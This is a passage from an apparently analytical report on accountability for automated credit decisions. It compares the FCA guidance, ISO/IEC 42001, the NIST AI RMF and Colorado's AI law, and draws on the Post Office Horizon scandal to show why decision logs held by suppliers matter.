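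Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA's examples include 20 short case studies and cover AI that a firm buys or that staff use to support their decisions. The examples would therefore cover a UK lender using vendor A's score, even though a loan officer confirms each refusal. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that firms may organise accountability in different ways but should be able to explain who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

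The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 86% of firms in a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England now use AI, and that the FCA thinks many are still underinvesting in governance.

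The examples do not create new rules, and senior managers still have to work out how much checking is reasonable. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. The complaint seems fair, but the TSB notice is still more useful to managers than the instruction to seek appropriate information and expertise, because it shows which letters a real executive accepted and what he failed to ask.

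This issue will matter more as firms let AI do more. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* summarises the five levels of autonomy described in the Mills Review, a July 2026 review for the FCA. At the fourth level, AI prepares the work and a person signs off on the important steps, as the loan officer does. At the fifth, AI carries out approved actions and a person only monitors it. Nobody looks at the applicant's file before she is refused, so the person who allowed the system to work this way is the obvious one to answer for the refusal.

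### Does naming someone create a scapegoat?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human. In Elish's examples, which include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems they had to work with.

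The loan officer who signs the refusals is the person at the lender most likely to be blamed, as Green's critique of human oversight would predict. Naming a more senior owner should move some of the blame to the level where the lender chose vendor A and set how many files an officer must process in a day. But it could also create a new scapegoat if the lender names a middle manager who can neither stop the system nor pay for repairs.

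Abarca does not fit Elish's description well. He sat on the bank's executive committee, chaired the committee that oversaw delivery of the migration and had helped to postpone it from November 2017. The PRA fined him for his own conduct, and Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* emphasises that the regulator made direct findings about the assurance he gave the board. Macfarlanes wonders whether a future case might hold a manager liable for the failings of staff. That would be closer to scapegoating, unless the manager had ignored signs of those failings.

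The outcome is still somewhat uncomfortable because many people contributed to the decision. The directors knew that the bank could not see all of SABIS's risks, Sabadell had wanted the migration finished by the end of 2017, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. The much larger fine on TSB partly reflected this shared responsibility, but a fine on a company falls on its owners and does not identify which executives should have acted differently.

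The usual reply to Elish's concern, rightly, is that responsibility must come with power and a budget, but an organisation can promise both in a job description and still withhold them. A practical safeguard is to make whoever refuses an owner's request responsible for the resulting risk. If the owner asks in writing to pause the use of vendor A's debt data, or for four weeks of staff time to redo old decisions, and a director says no, the director's name and reasons go into the record. Some owners would make excessive requests to protect themselves, so each request should identify a specific fault and the money or staff time needed to fix it.

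This would also show the lender whether it has named the right person. If the owner needs the sales director's permission to stop using faulty data, the lender should either let the owner decide alone or name the sales director in the register.

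## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF ask for

Many organisations take their list of AI safeguards from one of two documents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard that outside auditors can certify organisations against. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify organisations against it. Both documents cover responsibility, reporting and suppliers, but a lender could follow either one and still be unable to tell a refused borrower which debt figure it had used.

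ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF are both still in their first version. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 adopted in 2026 keeps the title of the original (ISO, 2023). NIST has announced a revision in a notice above its *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists all of the framework's recommendations. ISO sells its standard, but India has adopted it as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), which reproduces the text word for word.

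### How an organisation chooses its controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for the AI itself. The lender would need a policy, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities, internal audits and a way to correct faults. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a scoring model and no deadline for answering an applicant.

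Anyone who claims to conform must meet the requirements in the main clauses. Annex A then lists 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with a risk, and the organisation decides which of them it needs. Under clause 6.1.3, the lender would go through these steps:

1. It assesses the risks of its scoring model, including the consequences for applicants, and decides how to treat them.
2. It works out which controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary.
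3. It adds controls of its own if those in Annex A are not enough.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and excluded.
5. The responsible managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

An entry in the statement might read, "External reporting: included, because a refusal may be unfair. Applicants can write to the complaints address." The lender can exclude a control if its risk assessment finds the control unnecessary and no outside rule requires it.

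Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control. It contains most of the detail that could help the refused borrower, but the lender does not have to explain why it ignored any of it. In a note to its definition of a control, ISO also says that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

### Who is responsible

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign the responsibilities and authority for relevant roles and to tell the organisation about them. It specifies only two responsibilities: making sure that the management system conforms to the standard, and reporting to top management on how well it performs. A compliance manager who has never seen a loan file could do both without having to answer for vendor A's model.

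Control A.3.2 is broader but leaves the choice of AI roles to "the needs of the organization". Its guidance suggests twelve areas that may need someone in charge, including human oversight, data quality and supplier relationships, but not appeals. The guidance on technical documentation comes closest to asking for a named owner, since it suggests recording who is accountable for a system's use, especially when it fails or changes. The lender could probably satisfy A.3.2 with a chart that gives each area to a department, even if nobody in those departments had the powers an owner needs.

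### Reporting a concern

Under control A.3.3, the organisation must have a process for reporting concerns about its role in an AI system. The guidance describes an internal whistleblowing channel where employees and contractors can report anonymously or in confidence, without reprisals. Qualified staff have the power to investigate and resolve the reports, and they inform management promptly. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her superiors about Robodebt, had nothing like this. Such a channel would have helped her only if the investigators could overrule managers who wanted the scheme to continue.

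The guidance gives people outside the organisation a much weaker way to raise concerns than it gives a loan officer who doubts the model. The standard defines an "interested party" as anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are, so a borrower the model helped to refuse is one. Control A.8.3 requires the lender to let interested parties report adverse impacts. The guidance on this control adds little except an example, unfairness, and does not suggest that anyone should investigate the report, answer it or change the decision.

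The other controls on information don't close this gap. A.8.2 and A.8.4 concern information for a system's users, who at the lender are most naturally the loan officers. The guidance suggests telling users how and when to override the system. A.8.5 requires the lender to determine and document its obligations to report information to interested parties, but those obligations must come from elsewhere, such as a law or a contract.

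Appeals can enter the management system in the same way. The lender's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which covers any appeal that Colorado's law or the GDPR requires, but the standard does not add an appeal where the law provides none.

### Logs, responsible use and suppliers

Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide when its AI systems should keep event logs, which must at least be kept while the systems are in use. The guidance suggests recording the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs that fall outside its intended range. A score of 0.71 is within that range, so the lender could follow the guidance without saving it. The logs are mainly meant to show whether the system is working properly. The lender should keep them for as long as the system's intended use requires, within its own retention policy and any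 legal limits. Once the lender has moved to vendor B, it could argue that the intended use of vendor A's model has ended.

Three controls require the lender to define its processes (A.9.2) and objectives (A.9.3) for using AI responsibly, and to use each system according to the intended uses in its documentation (A.9.4). The guidance suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system as one possible measure. It also suggests considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all. Green wants public agencies to justify why it is appropriate before they adopt an algorithm.

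The third-party controls are meant to keep an organisation accountable when it buys AI from a supplier. Under A.10.2, the lender must allocate responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. A.10.3 requires the lender to have a process for ensuring that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI. According to the guidance, if a supplier's system could harm people in ways that conflict with this approach, the lender should require the supplier to correct it. A.10.4 concerns customers' needs and expectations, which for vendor A means those of the lender, not the applicant.

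None of these controls covers the end of a contract. The main clauses do require new risk and impact assessments when someone proposes a significant change, and replacing the vendor should count as one. But the lender would naturally assess how vendor B's model might affect future applicants, and nothing requires it to consider the people it refused using vendor A's model.

Clause 10.2 is more useful to them. An organisation that fails to meet a requirement must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, find the cause and check for similar failures. Suppose the lender's own data rules, which control A.7.4 covers, require debt figures to be less than 30 days old. Vendor A's three-month-old figures break that rule, so the lender has to look for other cases and should find the 210 refusals that relied on them. If the rules require only "reliable" data, the lender can argue that nothing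 went wrong. A mistake by a model that stays within its accepted error rate breaks no rule either, though it harms the applicant just as much.

### The outcomes in the NIST framework

The AI RMF consists of 72 outcomes, grouped under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers dealing with them. NIST states that the framework is not a checklist and that organisations may select the outcomes that suit them. Each outcome describes a desirable state, and a separate playbook, also voluntary, suggests how to reach it.

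Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear throughout the organisation. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems from those of people who oversee them. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks, which should make it harder to blame the loan officer for a model the executives chose. But "executive leadership" can mean a whole committee, without naming one responsible person. The UK regulator could pursue one TSB executive partly because his statement of responsibilities assigned the migration to him.

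Map 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. "Assess" could mean anything from adding files with known errors to the officers' queue and counting how many they catch, to having a manager read the procedure once a year and approve it.

Measure 3.3 is the outcome that matters most to the refused borrower. It calls for processes that let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the organisation to build these processes into its evaluation of the system. The second requirement addresses what went wrong in Robodebt, where the department treated hundreds of appeals it had lost as isolated cases. Measure 3.3 does not specify who hears an appeal, how soon they must answer or whether they can change the result. An organisation could therefore reject every appeal, count the rejections in its evaluation and still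 claim to have achieved the outcome.

Manage 4.1 calls for monitoring plans that include appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery and change management. Under Manage 2.4, the organisation should have working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know that doing so is their job. At the lender, that would allow someone to suspend refusals based on vendor A's stale data. It would have worked less well against Robodebt, because officials intended that system to average people's income. Govern 1.1, which covers understanding and managing legal requirements, is more relevant to that failure.

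Several outcomes deal with outside suppliers. Manage 3.1 calls for regular monitoring of the risks they bring, which could reveal that vendor A's debt data were out of date. Govern 6.1 calls for policies on these risks, but the only risk it specifies is infringement of intellectual property or other rights. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case high-risk third-party data or AI systems fail, but a contract running out is not such a failure. Govern 1.7 comes closer to covering that case, since it calls for organisations to phase out AI systems safely and without becoming less trustworthy. A careful lender would take that to include keeping the evidence for past decisions, but the outcome does not mention it.

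### The two side by side

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | People can report adverse impacts (A.8.3). **Silent** on appeals. | People can appeal outcomes (Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1). **Silent** on who decides, how soon and with what authority. |
| Escalation | Staff can report concerns (A.3.3), and the organisation looks for similar failures (10.2). **Silent** on how many lost appeals should force a response. | Lines of communication are clear (Govern 2.1), and appeals feed into evaluation (Measure 3.3). **Silent** on how many lost appeals should force a response. |
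| Owner | Top management assigns responsibility for the management system (5.3), and the organisation assigns other roles as needed (A.3.2). **Silent** on one named person for each AI system. | Leadership answers for risk decisions (Govern 2.3), and someone can deactivate a system (Manage 2.4). **Silent** on one named person for each AI system. |
| Logs | Systems keep event logs while in use (A.6.2.8). **Silent** on a full record of each decision. | The organisation monitors systems in use (Measure 2.4) and documents how it handles errors (Manage 4.3). **Silent** on logs. |
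| Change of vendor | The organisation allocates responsibilities (A.10.2) and reassesses risks (8.2). **Silent** on evidence held by a former vendor. | The organisation plans for suppliers' failures (Govern 6.2) and for retiring systems (Govern 1.7). **Silent** on evidence held by a former vendor. |

NIST has published a comparison, based on the final draft of the ISO standard, for organisations that have adopted one document and want to know how much of the other they already cover. It matches Measure 3.3 with the guidance on information for users, external reporting and communicating incidents, none of which provides for an appeal. It matches Govern 1.7 with the guidance on operation and monitoring, which does not discuss retiring a system. The comparison is a reasonable guide to related passages, but a lender that treated it as proof of equivalence could mark the outcome on appeals as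 met without offering any appeal.

### An audit of the lender

Suppose the lender seeks certification under ISO/IEC 42001 shortly after moving to vendor B. It gives the auditor its AI policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability, internal audit reports, management review minutes and evidence for individual controls. All of these could be in order and the refused borrower's appeal could still fail.

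| What the auditor sees | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| A chart that makes the credit risk department responsible for suppliers | The manager who dealt with vendor A has left, and no one else will reopen the refusal |
| An address for reporting adverse impacts | Staff thank the applicant for her letter and file it |
| Logs showing that vendor A's model ran without faults | The logs contain neither her score nor the debt figure |
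| Vendor A's technical documentation and a contract dividing responsibilities | The contract has ended and vendor A has deleted her data |
| Training certificates for the loan officers | They confirm every refusal below 0.72 |
| A risk assessment of the move to vendor B | It covers only future applicants |

For the NIST framework, the lender would probably prepare its own assessment, listing the outcomes it had selected and the evidence for each. It could honestly claim to use the framework even if it left out Measure 3.3.

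A diligent auditor could still find some of these problems. The standard requires the lender to monitor whether its controls work and to consider corrective action if they do not. An auditor who asked what happened to the last ten letters sent to the complaints address would learn whether anyone acted on them. But if the lender had promised only to receive reports, the auditor might have no grounds to object that nobody reconsidered the decisions.

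The lender can give auditors better grounds by writing stricter rules for itself, because internal audits must check its own requirements as well as the standard's. It could add a control to its statement of applicability requiring that reviewers can retrieve, within two working days, the inputs, score and reasons for any refusal in the past three years, including refusals based on a former vendor's score. The auditor could then pick five old refusals, including some based on vendor A's scores, and ask to see the files.

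### What a certificate shows

A certificate shows that an outside body examined the lender's management system and concluded that it met the standard, not that the scoring model is accurate or that any particular refusal was right. It may not cover the scoring model at all, because Clause 4.3 lets an organisation set the boundaries of its management system. The lender could seek certification for its customer-service chatbot and leave out credit decisions, so anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope first. Likewise, a certificate that vendor A holds covers vendor A's management system, not how the lender uses the scores.

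Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to ISO (2025), it adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, audit time, follow-up surveillance, withdrawal of certificates and appeals. The appeals are presumably for organisations that dispute the certification body's decision, not for applicants those organisations have rejected. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the certification market is new.

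These rules should make certificates more reliable. An auditor with no knowledge of machine learning might accept a log without noticing that it omits the model's version. Certificates issued before July 2025 predate the rules, so a buyer comparing two vendors should check when each certificate was issued. Better auditors cannot make up for gaps in ISO/IEC 42001, though, because they assess organisations against its requirements. The standard does not require an appeal.

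The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports in an article that auditors mainly use the statement of applicability to assess an organisation's controls. That is sensible, since the statement lists what the organisation has committed itself to, but it also means that the lender decides much of what it will be audited against.

### For and against flexible standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for organisations of any size, whether they develop AI or only use it. A single detailed rulebook would not suit both a credit union that buys one score and a hospital group with fifty diagnostic tools, because they need different safeguards. A fixed list of logged fields would also become outdated quickly as firms moved from scoring models to AI agents. The standard shares its structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so an organisation that already uses one of those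 can add AI without setting up a separate management system. This makes adoption more likely, and adopters must then do work that might otherwise never happen, such as assessing how a system could harm individuals.

Detailed rules can also produce empty safeguards, as Colorado's example of the refused store credit card showed. An organisation determined to avoid a rule's purpose can nearly always comply on paper, but flexible standards at least let a conscientious organisation go further.

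Critics can reply that the flexibility mostly benefits the organisation, which chooses the scope, the criteria for acceptable risk, the controls and the wording of its own requirements. Its managers accept the remaining risk, but much of it falls on other people. If the lender decides that one wrongful refusal in fifty is tolerable, the borrowers it wrongly refuses suffer the consequences of a decision they had no part in. The standard requires the lender to consider the effects on individuals, but not to obtain their agreement or compensate them.

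Which side is right depends partly on whether certified organisations correct more of their mistakes. It would help to compare how many refusals certified and uncertified lenders reverse on appeal, and to have independent reviewers check refusals that nobody appealed. Neither document requires anyone to publish such figures. Until they exist, the documents are reasonable tools for organising safeguards, but following them is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Their flexibility is also easier to justify while they are voluntary than when a law lets companies use them as a defence.

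### Colorado drops its safe harbour

Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, following a recognised risk management framework for AI would have improved a company's position in court. Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) describes an affirmative defence for companies that complied with a nationally or internationally recognised framework and took specified steps to discover and correct violations. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, describes the protection as a rebuttable presumption based on the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. A company has to prove that it qualifies for an affirmative defence, while a rebuttable presumption leaves the other side to show that the company fell short.

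The 2026 Act dropped this safe harbour, which no company had used because the 2024 law never took effect. The new Act's sections on notices, records and human review, as the Colorado General Assembly passed them, do not mention either framework. So from January 2027, a certified lender that ignores a request for human review cannot use its certificate as a defence under the Act. The certificate might still help the lender show that it trained its reviewers or kept its records.

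The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the loss less significant than it looks. The old law imposed a vague duty of reasonable care, so companies wanted a defence in case a court later decided that they had not been careful enough. The new duties are clearer, so companies have less need of a defence. The firm's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". The firm advises businesses, and its wording suggests that some of the paperwork would have been more useful in court than to applicants.

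The paperwork still had some value. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objects that the new Act removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado dropped both these duties and the legal protection for following a framework, though it could have dropped only the protection. Companies that had prepared for the old law must now decide whether to continue their risk programmes voluntarily.

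Not every state has followed Colorado. Utah added a safe harbour in 2025 for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The same compliance programme may therefore protect a company in Utah but not in Colorado.

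## Post Office Horizon: evidence held by the supplier

For more than a decade the UK Post Office used figures from its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute people who ran its branches. The supplier, Fujitsu, operated Horizon and kept the most detailed record of what happened at each counter. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

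Horizon is ordinary software, not AI, but the Post Office depended on Fujitsu's records much as the invented lender depends on vendor A's. Even when a log exists, the deployer may not be able to get it easily, the affected person may never see it, and an outsider may have no good reason to trust it.

### Shortfalls that nobody could dispute on screen

Sub-postmasters ran branches under contract to the Post Office. Every four or five weeks they counted their cash and stock and entered the totals in Horizon, which compared them with its own records. If the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for it.

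In 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability in a claim by more than 500 sub-postmasters. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, explains that sub-postmasters had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 at once and could ask for time to pay a larger one. Horizon's designers had deliberately left out a button for recording a dispute. Sub-postmasters could not open the branch for the next period until they completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. They could ring a helpline, but Horizon kept no record that they disputed the figure.

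Sub-postmasters could print their own transaction logs, at first for the past 42 days and later for 60. The logs were printed on till rolls, and even one day's printout for a busy branch was very long. Many faults arose in central systems that these logs did not cover. Fraser concluded that sub-postmasters could not identify the cause of a shortfall without the Post Office's cooperation.

### The record at Fujitsu

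The audit data included every keystroke at the counter. Fujitsu's contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete, and Fraser considered the trail the best available evidence of what had happened in a branch. Post Office staff could not open it, so they had to send Fujitsu an audit record query (ARQ).

In *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, Patterson (2023) told the public inquiry how Fujitsu supplied branch records to the Post Office in 2005. A Fujitsu analyst retrieved the files from the archive, rebuilt the branch's messages from them and copied selected fields into a spreadsheet. These normally showed the user, counter, transaction, time, product, quantity and value. The analyst then posted the spreadsheet to the Post Office on a CD. A witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that staff handled all requests for such records in an isolated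 secure room.

A sub-postmaster who received the spreadsheet therefore had an extract that Fujitsu had prepared and the Post Office had passed on. Patterson could not confirm that this data alone was enough to tell whether Horizon had worked correctly at a branch.

Fujitsu also deleted much of the archive. Until January 2004 it kept audit data for 18 months, and after that for seven years. In June 2014 it agreed with the Post Office to suspend deletion, so the archive now goes back only to about June 2007, seven years after Horizon's introduction. The inquiry asked for the original data behind a February 2004 spreadsheet that the Post Office had disclosed in its civil case against a sub-postmaster, Lee Castleton, but Fujitsu no longer had the data. A search of other files found one CD, which covered three later weeks.

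### What it cost to ask

Fraser reports that Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, although the parties could not agree on the exact charges. Fujitsu (2024), in its closing submissions on this phase of the inquiry, describes the contracts differently. From the end of 2002, the contracts set a yearly maximum for requests that needed analysis or a witness statement. The Post Office paid an annual charge rather than a fee per request, and the charge could rise if it wanted a higher maximum. From 2006, the two companies could agree on extra work case by case.

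These accounts may be compatible, because an agreement on extra work could include a price. Fujitsu stresses that the Post Office had accepted the limits and could renegotiate them at any time. Fujitsu has an interest in saying this, but Fraser also rejected the charges as an excuse for not getting the data when someone faced suspension, termination or prosecution. Some internal Post Office documents suggested that cost had discouraged requests.

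Patterson counted about 2,400 requests from November 2002 onwards, or roughly 115 a year. Since 2006 the Post Office has issued more than 100,000 "transaction corrections" a year, which adjust a branch's accounts when its data don't match a bank's or another client's. Experts for both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before issuing them.

The gap between 115 and 100,000 is not a failure rate, because one request could cover a whole month at a branch and the sub-postmasters' own expert accepted that checking every correction would be too slow and expensive. Fraser's narrower criticism was that the Post Office should have consulted the audit data whenever a sub-postmaster disputed the accounts. The figures also do not show how many prosecutions went ahead without the data.

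The Post Office could not tell how often its corrections were wrong, because it had no comprehensive record of how many challenges to them succeeded. It had wrongly issued 23% of the corrections involving the bank Santander that sub-postmasters disputed.

### What the summary reports left out

The Post Office relied on management reports from systems such as Credence instead of the audit data. The reports did not record every keystroke, so they could show that a transaction had happened without showing what the sub-postmaster had done.

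In October 2012 a Credence report recorded that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it but paid the Post Office, then hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. The Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins later checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and the error would probably have stayed hidden if the sub-postmaster had not done so.

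Credence had other weaknesses. Its timestamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young found that some users could change Credence reports, including ones used as audit evidence, without a documented request or approval.

The lender could make the same mistake with a screen that says only "refused: debt too high for income". A reviewer who checks the applicant's appeal against that screen will find that the screen matches the refusal letter, because both came from the same out-of-date debt figure.

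### Bugs, remote access and missing logs

Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects, and Fraser found more. One went undiscovered for five years. Fraser found that the original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor was only slightly better until a further change in 2017. He did not decide what had caused any particular person's shortfall, but he rejected the Post Office's position that Horizon was extremely unlikely to be responsible.

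Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete transaction data in branch accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had publicly denied this, and Fujitsu's witnesses accepted it only after Roll, a former employee, described how it worked. An inserted transaction could look as though the sub-postmaster had made it.

That made the logs of Fujitsu's own work essential, but they were very poor. There were none for the most powerful user accounts before 2009. Until July 2015 the logs recorded when someone logged on and off but not what they did in between. The experts agreed that even the later logs were not useful evidence about remote access. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, and nobody could establish what they had changed each time. Fujitsu had let its whole support team hold that role for years, against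 its internal rules.

Fujitsu also kept records of incidents and known errors, which were some of the most revealing evidence at the trial. They showed staff discussing bugs that had existed for years, and closing cases as user error after ruling it out. Fujitsu did not disclose about 5,000 of its known-error records until September 2019, months after the trial ended.

### Faults in the audit data itself

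Fujitsu protected the archive with a checksum, a number calculated from the data when they were first stored. Recalculating it later would reveal any alteration to the archive, but not whether data were missing before storage or went missing from an extract afterwards. Patterson describes examples of both kinds of missing data.

In 2003 Fujitsu answered a request about the Forest Gate branch with a spreadsheet that left out 11,135 entries, because the request had exceeded the space on its server. The analyst who prepared it said in a witness statement that the information appeared exactly as it did in the archive. Fujitsu found the omission in 2004, when a colleague extracted the data again because the analyst would be away during the trial.

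Between May 2007 and November 2008, a fault in Horizon could stop new entries from being recorded. It could occur when an evening process locked a branch's records for too long while someone was balancing the accounts, and Horizon could still show the balancing as successful. Fujitsu drafted two paragraphs about the problem for its standard witness statement. After an exchange with the Post Office's head of criminal law, a Post Office investigator told Fujitsu to leave them out and carry on with "Business As Usual".

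Fujitsu then checked 195 requests and found 27 instances of the fault, but concluded that none had affected transactions or balancing. That conclusion may have been right, but defendants had no chance to test it because the final witness statement did not mention the fault.

Two years later Fujitsu and the Post Office did disclose a problem. About a third of the spreadsheets made with a new extraction tool contained duplicate transactions, including data for the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster accused of theft. The two companies agreed on wording to explain this in witness statements. A jury convicted Misra in 2010, and the conviction stood until April 2021.

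### Four claims a lender might make about its log

A lender that says "we have the logs" may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What could still be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The log exists | Vendor A deletes debt figures before applicants have to appeal | Compare how long vendor A keeps them with the time allowed for appeals |
| The lender can get it | Each request takes weeks or uses up a yearly allowance | Request five old refusals and note the time and cost |
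| The applicant can see it | She receives the score but not the debt figure or its date | Give a colleague only what she would receive and see if they can spot a planted error |
| An outsider can trust it | Vendor A's staff changed a figure and left no trace | Have someone independent compare entries with creditors' records and inspect the log of vendor A's own changes |

A lender can pass the first two tests and still leave the applicant in the position of a sub-postmaster. A detailed record that only the lender can consult may even make her position worse, since the lender can choose which parts to rely on.

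### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed it in 1999, shortly before Horizon reached every branch.

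The presumption let prosecutors present Horizon's figures without first proving that Horizon worked, though they still had to prove guilt. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, a defendant could require the prosecution to prove that Horizon worked by showing that the software may not have functioned correctly. The evidence for this was in Fujitsu's error records and audit data, which defendants could get only through the organisation prosecuting them.

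Prosecutors had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence. But after Misra's conviction, a Post Office lawyer complained about the number of disclosure requests in an email quoted by Computer Weekly. Another Computer Weekly article reports that in 2010 Rob Wilson, the head of criminal law, argued against investigating Horizon because it would be inappropriate to continue prosecutions during an investigation. The Post Office thus had a reason not to look for the evidence that defendants needed.

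One defence of the presumption is that courts would waste time if someone had to prove every till, phone and breathalyser worked. That is a good reason for some presumption, but a weaker one for applying it to a complex system when the other side holds all the records of its faults.

The government conceded in a press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. Between January and April 2025, it asked for evidence on reform. EWI reports that any change would cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device only captures or records. That line may be hard to draw in a case like Horizon, where the keystroke log looks like a recording but the shortfall is a calculation.

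PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argued that prosecutors and developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. It also said prosecutors should acknowledge that errors by probabilistic systems, which occur even without a malfunction, can help the defence.

The presumption was still in place in March 2026. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), Lord Beamish called it an absurdity and asked the minister to pursue the issue through the procedural rules for both civil and criminal courts. The refused borrower's dispute would be civil, so a reform limited to criminal trials would not help her.

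### The inquiry's findings so far

The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. According to City AM, the inquiry found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. Managers at both companies nevertheless "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data were accurate. The volume mainly concerns the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. At the start of 2026 the rest of the report had no publication date, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

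In its December 2024 closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office admitted that when it separated from Royal Mail in 2012, nobody had briefed new directors and executives about its prosecutions or about how central Horizon data were to those cases. It also lacked clear lines of accountability for reporting prosecutions to the board. Investigators who hesitated to pay for audit data therefore had no obvious senior person to ask, unlike staff at TSB, where one executive was responsible for the supplier.

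### Reading the old data after Horizon

The Post Office's board heard in July 2016 that its IT was not fit for purpose, and in January 2017 executives discussed building an alternative. Horizon was still in use in 2024. That year the Post Office was investigating an allegation that a former executive had misrepresented the option of buying an off-the-shelf replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*.

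The delay has kept the old data with Fujitsu, which knows how to read them, but it has also prolonged the Post Office's dependence on the company. Fujitsu's promise not to delete audit data is temporary, and the companies have renewed it periodically, most recently in February 2023, according to Patterson's statement. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's published evidence includes a June 2024 bulk request for audit data and a letter about ending the Fujitsu agreement.

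A new supplier would need more than a copy of the archive. The duplicates in Misra's case appeared because the new extraction software did not discard them automatically, as the old software had. During another migration in 2015, someone edited a configuration file by hand, which caused Horizon to archive the same files twice. Those duplicates appeared in requests the following year. In 2021 Fujitsu told the Post Office that some data from before 2010 existed on only one of its two archive servers. An analyst who searched the wrong server had to notice that data was missing and search the other.

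Before Fujitsu's service ends, the Post Office should therefore run a sample of old queries on the new system and compare the results with the original spreadsheets and any surviving original files. Its exit terms need to cover the extraction software and the list of known faults as well as the data. The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a file of vendor A's codes is of little use if nobody still at the lender knows which code means "debt figure out of date".

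People still need these records. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's warning that compensation schemes may miss eligible people because records are incomplete. The police had eight suspects by the end of 2025, and Computer Weekly expects no trials of Post Office or Fujitsu staff before 2027 or 2028. Horizon's old data may be used at those trials as evidence against some of the people who controlled access to it.

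## What a decision log must contain and how to make it checkable

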